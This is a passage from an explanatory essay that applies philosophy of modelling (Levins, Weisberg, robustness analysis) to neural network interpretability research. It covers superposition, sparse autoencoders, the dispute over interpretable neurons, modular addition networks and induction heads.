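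Sullivan replies that Schelling's chequerboard does not resemble a city either. On accounts of representation that rely on a key, a network can represent melanomas without resembling them, much as somebody who knows a photograph's colours are inverted can still use it to learn what a person looks like. Philosophers who reject such accounts can still treat the network as a source of how-possibly explanations. Either way, Sullivan thinks we should ask whether the network's idealisations do harm, rather than whether it resembles its target.

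This makes it easier for a network to count as a representation, but it does not provide the key. Sullivan accepts that the key may be unknown, and adds that researchers first need a method for finding out what the network responds to, and that this method is also an idealised model. The method developed from the toy model of superposition fits this description closely, because it uses one trained network to study another.

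### Sparse autoencoders

If a language model's activations are a compressed version of a longer list of features, it may be possible to recover the longer list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. It takes a list of activations, a, calculates a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from it:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)

a′ = Df + d

Training adjusts the tables of weights E and D and the constants c and d to lower

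|a − a′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises many large entries in f, and λ sets the balance between the two. Engineers usually keep the columns of D at a fixed length, since training could otherwise lower the second term just by shrinking f and stretching D. Each column of D is a direction in the language model's activations and a candidate feature. Elhage and colleagues chose the features and observed how a network compressed them, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to estimate unknown features from activations that are already compressed.

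In 2023 researchers at Anthropic tried this on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder produced more than 4,000 candidate features, many of which responded to a single recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or legal language. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial language models, and extracted millions of features. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers fixed this feature's activity far above its usual range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

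The bridge experiment is better evidence than a list of passages that activate a feature, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. But it concerns only one direction among millions. The general finding that activations break down into sparse features was partly built into the method, because the penalty forces the autoencoder to use few features at a time and the equation for a′ allows it to combine them only by adding directions. As with Tinbergen's eight-year wave, obtaining a result that the method requires does not test whether the result is true.

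A better test is how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated what happens when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones inside a language model. The model's predictions usually became about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. So the autoencoders were missing a good deal of what the language models used. Papers often made the damage look small by reporting the rise in loss on a linear scale. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls.

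In 2025, as a different control, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with the architecture of a language model but random weights. They used an automated test to score how easy the resulting features were to interpret, and the features scored about as well as those from trained networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so high scores cannot show that an autoencoder has found something a network learned. The scores may be similar because text itself consists of many rare, overlapping ingredients, and random weights largely preserve this structure. Some features from trained networks clearly reflect learning, but the usual average scores do not separate them from the rest.

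Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared autoencoders with the simplest alternative, the language model's own neurons. They found that neurons describe the model's calculations as sparsely as autoencoders do, and used them to trace the circuits, or groups of connected parts, behind particular behaviours. If neurons work equally well, it is harder to justify adding an autoencoder, which is a separate network.

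Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its former main aim of breaking networks down into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the needs of current safety work, such as investigating why Claude has misbehaved. The change is therefore weak evidence for or against superposition.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition could occur in two places in a language model. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or word fragment). Each layer reads from this list and adds to it, and many of the additions come from blocks of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation.

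Elhage and colleagues had explained that a single coordinate of the residual stream has no special meaning, because one could rotate all the directions in the stream, adjust the weights to match, and have a network that behaves identically. Neurons are different because each neuron's value goes through a nonlinear function separately. Superposition therefore makes neurons polysemantic only when it occurs among the neurons themselves.

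Part of the case for superposition in the residual stream is that the stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each token has its own direction, most of these directions must overlap.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this kind of overlap to explain scaling laws, the regular way a language model's loss falls as the model grows. They started from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and controlled how much superposition occurred by varying how strongly training shrinks the weights.

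With weak superposition, a network with m dimensions stores roughly the m most common features, and the loss comes from the ones it leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^β, with β above 1, then the total frequency of the missing features, and therefore the loss, is roughly proportional to 1/m^(β−1). This power law in the loss depends on the power law in the feature frequencies.

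With strong superposition, the network stores nearly everything and the loss comes from interference. A short argument gives the rate at which it falls. Take two random directions of length one in m dimensions, and turn the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap between them is now just the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average. If the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, then

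loss from interference ∝ 1/m

Doubling the number of dimensions should therefore halve this part of the loss for many distributions of feature frequencies. Liu, Liu and Gore compared this prediction with several families of open language models, treating tokens as the features. The overlaps shrank as expected, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.9. At that rate, doubling the dimensions divides the loss by about 1.87 instead of 2.

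This is the best example of a result from the toy model carrying over to language models, because it gave a numerical prediction that could have proved wrong. It does not establish that interference causes the scaling laws, since larger language models also have more layers and other theories also produce power laws. The result also does not depend on the pentagons and other regular shapes in the original toy model, because directions that overlap at random would give the same rate.

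Interference should also affect a network's weights. Two features with overlapping directions can look connected even if they never occur together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. They had already found interference weights in a toy model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku they had seen many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, but could only suggest that these were interference. They then trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure how much each connection changed the output and whether the change helped. A network of this size is a useful step between toy models and large language models, but the study assumes superposition and so cannot test it.

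*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) also challenges the toy model's assumption that features are directions. In the toy network, doubling a feature means more of the same feature, and adding two directions means that both features are present. Hewitt trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector steers towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Two others each steer towards one task but together steer towards a third, unrelated one. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, they may be unlike anything that arises when a language model reads ordinary text. Hewitt also grants that methods based on directions often work well. The experiments show that a direction need not have a single meaning, but they don't show how often features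 are directions in practice.

### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the other half of the theory. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition among neurons. Cammarata had helped to collect some of that evidence from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there to recover later. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers it. Another well-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

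Cammarata also retrained the classifier, which gives stronger evidence than reinterpreting two old examples. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the layout, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than responding to unrelated things, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each.

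This contradicts what most people had concluded from the toy model, that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together. The results probably differ because Elhage and colleagues made the features independent in their main experiments, so there was no broader category for the network to represent instead. The merging they saw with correlated features looks much like Cammarata's general-purpose car neuron.

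For language models, Cammarata's evidence is less direct. In 2023 Anthropic rated neurons in its one-layer language model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions. Cammarata attributes many of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

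A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so Cammarata counts positive and negative values separately. In each of the toy model's opposite pairs, each pole has exactly one job, so Cammarata's method would count both as clean. The 90 per cent figure therefore cannot rule out this kind of sharing. Cammarata also warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

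Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Qwen language model more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored. This mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which let another language model tell a passage that activates a neuron from a random one 95 per cent of the time. Most neurons had one role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, but Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

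Their sparsity figure came from a single language model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 other models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That makes it harder to follow everything a large language model is doing, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. The result does not show that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and inneratom-ai plan a separate test of the 90 per cent claim.

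Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Anthropic published a more direct test of the toy model in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about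 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

In the toy network that calculated absolute values, shared neurons added to the wrong outputs as well as the right ones. If language models often calculated this way, Shone and Dunlap should have found many neurons adding unrelated concepts together. Their result is good evidence that this is rare, at least where they looked. It is stronger evidence than Cammarata's count of jobs, because it concerns what neurons do rather than how a reader groups the passages that activate them.

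Shone and Dunlap confirmed that language models spread facts across many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so information can be spread out without being stored in unrelated neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used individual neurons to steer language models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

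The residual stream still has superposition, and neurons with clear and separate meanings would make it hard to avoid. The Llama model that Shone and Dunlap examined has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron adds its own direction to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap unless almost all of the neurons duplicate one another. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so these directions share the same space through much of the network.

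Linsefors (2026) defends this combination of views in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The toy network did learn to correct such errors, but it had too few neurons to handle every feature separately.

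## Modular addition networks and agreement across a family of models

One Qwen language model needed fewer than 8 per cent of its neurons at a time, but other language models needed far more. A finding from a single model may depend on a peculiarity of that model. Scientists often check for this by building several models with different assumptions and seeing whether the finding still holds, which philosophers call robustness analysis. Small modular addition networks are a good case for judging this method because researchers have trained so many versions of them.

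### The intersection of independent lies

The best-known statement of the idea is "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", from the population biologist Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred equations, with more parameters than anyone could measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and then can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins recommended treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

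Levins also described a result that fails this test. In the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

a population x grows at a rate set by r towards a ceiling K. When the ceiling varies, the equation implies that species with a high r have smaller average populations, because r also speeds up the crash whenever the population is above the ceiling. But suppose that predators remove a constant share p of the population, which adds −px to the right-hand side. With a steady ceiling, the population now settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the population from 500 to 750. Levins concluded that biologists could not assert the original result as a fact.

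In *Robustness Analysis*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg (2005) turned the idea into a procedure, using Volterra's predators and prey as an example. Adding a ceiling on the number of prey to the Lotka–Volterra equations removes the endless cycles, so the cycles are not robust. Fishing still increases the prey and reduces the predators, but by different amounts. If the ceiling in the earlier example is four times the number of prey before fishing, the prey still increase by 20 per cent, but the predators fall by a third instead of 20 per cent. This favours a cautious key that gives only the direction of the change.

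Weisberg's procedure starts with finding such a common result. The modellers next look for the structure that produces it in every model. In the predator-prey models, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The modellers then make a conditional claim about real populations that, other things being equal, wherever this structure exists, killing both predators and prey at once will increase the number of prey and reduce the number of predators. Finally, they keep changing the models to find out when the structure stops producing the result.

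### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that agreement among models proves very little. If modellers know that at least one of their models is true, anything all the models imply must be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, a shared implication can easily be false. Modellers use robustness analysis, the search for such shared implications, because all their models are idealised, so on this argument it fails in the cases where they need it.

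In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered that a model can be partly true. Suppose all the models share a part C and differ in their other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C together with each V implies the result R, and the Vs cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. Modellers can seldom cover every alternative, but the more they cover, the better their reason to think that C is responsible for R.

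This is a good reply to the objection, but it supports only the claim that C leads to R. Scientists still need observations to find out whether C is true of the target, as Levins and Weisberg accept. The dispute continues, and in a 2026 paper Lehtinen argues that agreement among derivations can confirm a result by strengthening its indirect links to evidence, without making it highly probable.

Another problem is how different the models have to be. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed that their errors should be independent. If five models each have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. But predator-prey models share most of their assumptions, so an error in one is likely to be in the others.

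Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, suggests that a new model helps when it rules out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants in case the shape of the first plant's pollen was the cause, then powdered minerals in case the cause was living matter. Each experiment was very similar to the one before, but the grains would probably have stayed still if the rival explanation had been correct. By the same reasoning, two nearly identical models can provide useful evidence if they differ in the one assumption that somebody suspects is responsible for their agreement.

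Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that this reasoning carries over from experiments to models. Moving molecules explain why Brown's grains moved. But if several computer models predict that a measure will end an epidemic, the measure's effectiveness cannot alone explain why they agree. The explanation also requires that the models be reliable about epidemics, which is hard to believe of all of them if their assumptions contradict one another.

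Small neural networks fall on both sides of this distinction. Researchers can compare them, as Brown compared powders, to learn why such networks behave as they do. When researchers use the same networks as stand-ins for a large language model, Harris's difficulty applies.

### A network that adds by rotation

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock, for example, p = 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. Each network received the numbers as arbitrary labels, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

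The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the network had placed the numbers on circles and was adding them by rotation.

A clock face shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn and another 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and it can combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

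cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock face, scores −1.

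With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart, where a step is 1/113 of a turn. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

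Regular waves in the network's activations suggested this explanation, and Nanda and colleagues also tested it. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When they used this sum in place of the real scores, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value. When they removed the waves at the five key frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, while removing the others slightly improved its performance. The explanation therefore described what they observed and also predicted the effects of changing the network.

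It also changed how they understood grokking. When only the key frequencies were kept, the loss had been falling well before accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and became accurate on new pairs when training removed what remained of the memorised answers.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues had not built in the circles, though they were a natural solution because counting past 112 leads back to 0. But attention could help with the multiplications in the identities in the transformers they studied. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each token contributes to the calculation at another token. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a normal transformer and one with constant attention to add modulo 59, and compared the two.

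Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The normal one used roughly the method of Nanda and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues call the "clock". The other averaged the positions of the two numbers, a method they call the "pizza". On a clock face, 9 + 5, 8 + 6 and 12 + 2 all equal 2. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of the third lies in the direction of 1, at the other end of the same line. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, and the network in effect determines which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

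The pizza has a weakness that the clock does not. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the answers are 12 and 10. More generally, the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get closer to being opposite. If x and y are the angles of the numbers and z is the angle of a possible answer, its score is

clock: cos(x + y − z)

pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z)

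Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to distinguish the two methods. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. Additional circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

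They then trained many networks with different widths and strengths of attention. The networks switched sharply between the two methods, and some used several imperfect pizzas at once. Others did not arrange the numbers in circles at all. The circles were therefore more robust than the clock, since they survived the change in attention that had produced the pizza, but they did not survive every change. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, stress that finding that a result is not robust can be useful. Here it pointed to a cause, which is that constant attention makes multiplication harder and averaging easier.

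### One algorithm or several?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the comparison from modular addition to other groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the ways of rearranging five objects, in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. The study found mixed evidence that networks converge on the same solution. One general algorithm described the networks it examined, but the components they learned were arbitrary. Even for addition modulo 113, networks that started from different random weights learned different frequencies.

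Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number within a certain range can be identified from its remainders after division by certain numbers. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 both when divided by 3 and when divided by 4.

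A prime such as 113 has no smaller divisors to use in this way. But a wave that completes 14 cycles over the 113 numbers repeats about every 8.07 numbers, so it nearly sorts them by their remainder when divided by 8. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and combining a few leaves only one. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in both transformers and simpler networks are active only on sets of nearly evenly spaced numbers like these.

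Agreement is easier to find when the description is more abstract, and a vague enough description would fit every network. This one is specific enough to imply that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for networks with more than one hidden layer or with trainable representations of the numbers. The distinction between clock and pizza is still useful alongside their algorithm, because predicting which sums a network will get wrong requires knowing how it combines the numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarises the distinction as adding angles, which requires multiplication, versus adding positions, which does not.

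Proofs have helped identify what the solutions have in common. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealised networks. One uses cosine waves throughout, another uses square waves, which jump between two values, and the third combines the two. All three almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for networks whose neurons use randomly shifted cosine waves, provided that each neuron's output shift is the sum of its two input shifts.

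In Levins's terms, the smoothness of the waves belongs to the variable part V, while their regular repetition may belong to the core C. The proofs establish that these arrangements are sufficient for correct addition, but not that training will find them, so the experiments are still necessary.

### How independent are these networks?

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies, published between 2022 and 2025, that found circular arrangements in networks trained on modular addition. This finding conflicts with a well-known theory of trained classifiers, which predicts that the output weights will spread over p − 1 dimensions instead of forming a circle. However, the studies used similar networks, so their results are not independent evidence.

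Harris describes a detective who questions a room full of people who have agreed to give the same answer. The detective learns nothing after the first reply. Retraining Nanda and colleagues' network from new random weights shows that their result did not depend on one starting point. It cannot show whether the circles depend on AdamW, a common method for adjusting weights, because every repetition uses it. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and saw no grokking when they trained without it or any similar constraint.

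A study that changes the training method is more informative. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) built up a network by adding neurons, and replaced the ReLU with a function that squares its input. The network learned modular addition in 35 rounds, and its weights again formed waves. AdamW and the ReLU are therefore both unlikely to be essential, although neuron pursuit, like AdamW, still adjusts weights to reduce a loss.

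The task has varied less. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found the same kind of waves in a transformer that added four numbers modulo 31, but nearly all the networks learn from tables of sums in which the numbers are arbitrary labels. This matters a great deal for the claim that networks represent numbers this way whatever they learn from, but not for the claim that modular addition itself leads networks to use waves, because the table is then part of the core. Researchers who train language models to misbehave also have to separate the effects of a trait from those of the training recipe.

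Researchers also study these networks with the same methods, and work on modular multiplication illustrates the danger of doing so. They usually look for waves with a Fourier transform, which expresses any list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Networks that add need only a few frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported a different pattern for multiplication, and other work suggested that multiplication required all the frequencies. It therefore seemed to need a different algorithm that was harder to understand.

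*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this difference to the choice of transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents. The result is 3⁵, or 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The multiplication network works this way, using a clock to add the exponents, and its waves become as simple as those in addition networks when the numbers are put in the order of their exponents.

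Here a shared method hid an agreement, but it could also create a false one. A Fourier transform can describe anything as waves, so finding waves means little unless a few of them account for nearly all of the network's behavior. The removal experiments of Nanda and colleagues are better evidence than the wave patterns alone. Removing five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the rest did no harm, which would be unlikely if the waves were only a convenient description.

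Most of the obvious rival explanations have therefore failed, at least for small networks that learn a table of modular sums. The circles do not depend on attention, on a particular prime or, apparently, on a particular optimiser. Orzack and Sober's objection has less force here than against a claim about fish, because the networks studied belong to the class the claim is about, rather than being false descriptions of it. But a language model does not learn arithmetic from such a table, so agreement among small networks cannot establish how it adds.

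### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, where numbers are written in decimal notation and have no upper limit. A circle that repeats every 100 numbers would put 3 and 103 at the same point. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that language models represent numbers as a helix, a shape like a spring, which combines circles with a straight line for the number's size. The main circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 38 + 45, the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, 3, because 8 + 5 is 13, which is 3 past 10. The circle that repeats every 100 gives 83.

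The study examined three language models with several billion parameters each, including GPT-J, and concluded that they add by a version of the clock algorithm. Replacing parts of the activations with fitted helices preserved much of the models' ability to add, so the helices carry information the models use to add. But the study did not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. The choice of periods also rested partly on assumption. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in a Fourier analysis, but the researchers included 100 partly because people count in tens.

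A small network that adds modulo 113 can use almost any frequency, and its random starting weights influence which ones it learns. In decimal notation, though, periods of 2, 5 and 10 all help with the last digit, so it makes sense that different language models would share them. Someone who had studied only the small networks might have predicted the circles but would have had no reason to predict these periods.

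In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a different mixture of methods. One set of features estimated the size of the sum. Another used the final 6 and 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5, much as a person remembers an entry in an addition table. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, so the model solved a modular problem as part of the sum. But a table with only a hundred entries is small enough to memorise, and a model that has memorised it doesn't need to compute the last digit by rotation.

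## Induction heads from small transformers to large ones

Induction heads are a better test than modular addition of whether findings from small networks hold in large ones, because the small networks were trained on text, as language models are. Researchers at Anthropic first found induction heads in two-layer transformers, then looked for them in language models of many sizes, up to 13 billion parameters.

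### What an attention head does

Attention heads move information between the lists of numbers that make up a transformer's residual stream, one for each token. Each layer usually has several heads. From the list at each token, a head calculates three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, it multiplies the query at i by the key at each token j up to that point, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

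a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The head averages the values using these weights, applies one more multiplication, and adds the result to the list at token i. A token that scores much higher than the others gets most of the attention. If one token scores 5 and nine others score 0, for example, the first gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94 per cent. Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens a head takes information from, and values determine what it copies.

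### Why an induction head needs two layers

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. After "A B … A" it raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

This takes two steps. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the one after it, so the list at "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head calculates a key at "Dursley" from that record and a query at the new "Mrs" from the word itself. The key and query match, so the head attends to "Dursley" and copies it.

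In a one-layer transformer, the key at "Dursley" can depend only on that word and its position, so it contains nothing about "Mrs" for the query to match. The network can still favour earlier words that often follow "Mrs" in general, but it can't look up which word followed it in this story.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer could perform the induction task only if it were very large. Suppose Alice has k bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. To be sure of answering Bob with a single message, Alice must send at least k bits. The network's input lists Alice's bits with a marker before each, a question mark for the bit Bob wants and a 0 for the others, and ends with another question mark. A network that performs the induction task will output the bit Bob wants.

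With one layer, each token adds a separate term to the sums in the attention formula. Alice could therefore add up the terms for the k bits and send Bob only the totals, which take roughly h × m × p bits for h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision. Since no message much shorter than k bits can work, h × m × p must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, one head per layer is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

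### The evidence of 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt without any change to the weights. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples followed by a new case. Olsson and colleagues measured more generally how much easier tokens become to predict later in a text, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th.

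"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 transformers. The small ones have one to six layers, some with only attention heads and others with blocks of neurons as well. Six are full-scale language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper measures in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. In networks with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave it, so a difference of 0.4 means the 500th token typically gets about e^0.4, or 1.5, times the probability of the 50th.

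Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a network became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues altered some networks so that each head could blend the key at a token with the key at the token before, which does the job of a previous-token head. One-layer networks then developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer networks developed it earlier. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small trained networks. Almost all the in-context learning in the attention-only networks seemed to come from induction heads.

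They did not repeat these removals in the full-scale models. The computation needed to test every head grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a network a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much. For the largest model they gave examples instead. One head that passed their test for induction also matched words across English, French and German. Another gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines with the same pattern, linking "January bird" to "April fish" rather than to "grey bird".

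Their last argument was an extrapolation. Every measurement looked much the same from small networks to large ones, so if the mechanism changed along the way, why was there no sign of it? They advised caution about this argument, and graded their best evidence for a modest claim and an ambitious one:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with neurons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
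| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

A rating of "medium" now looks too high for the ambitious claim about large models. Olsson and colleagues themselves noted that other heads might form at the same time in larger networks, and that the mechanism could change later in training.

### Induction heads at every size

The modest claim has held up well, beginning with the existence of the heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied language models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters and found that they could predict when induction heads form without knowing the size of the model. If B is the number of passages in each training step and C is the length of a passage in tokens, the heads appear after about

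N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, that is about 46 million tokens. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986. Induction heads did not form when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, presumably because such short passages contain too few repeated pairs of tokens.

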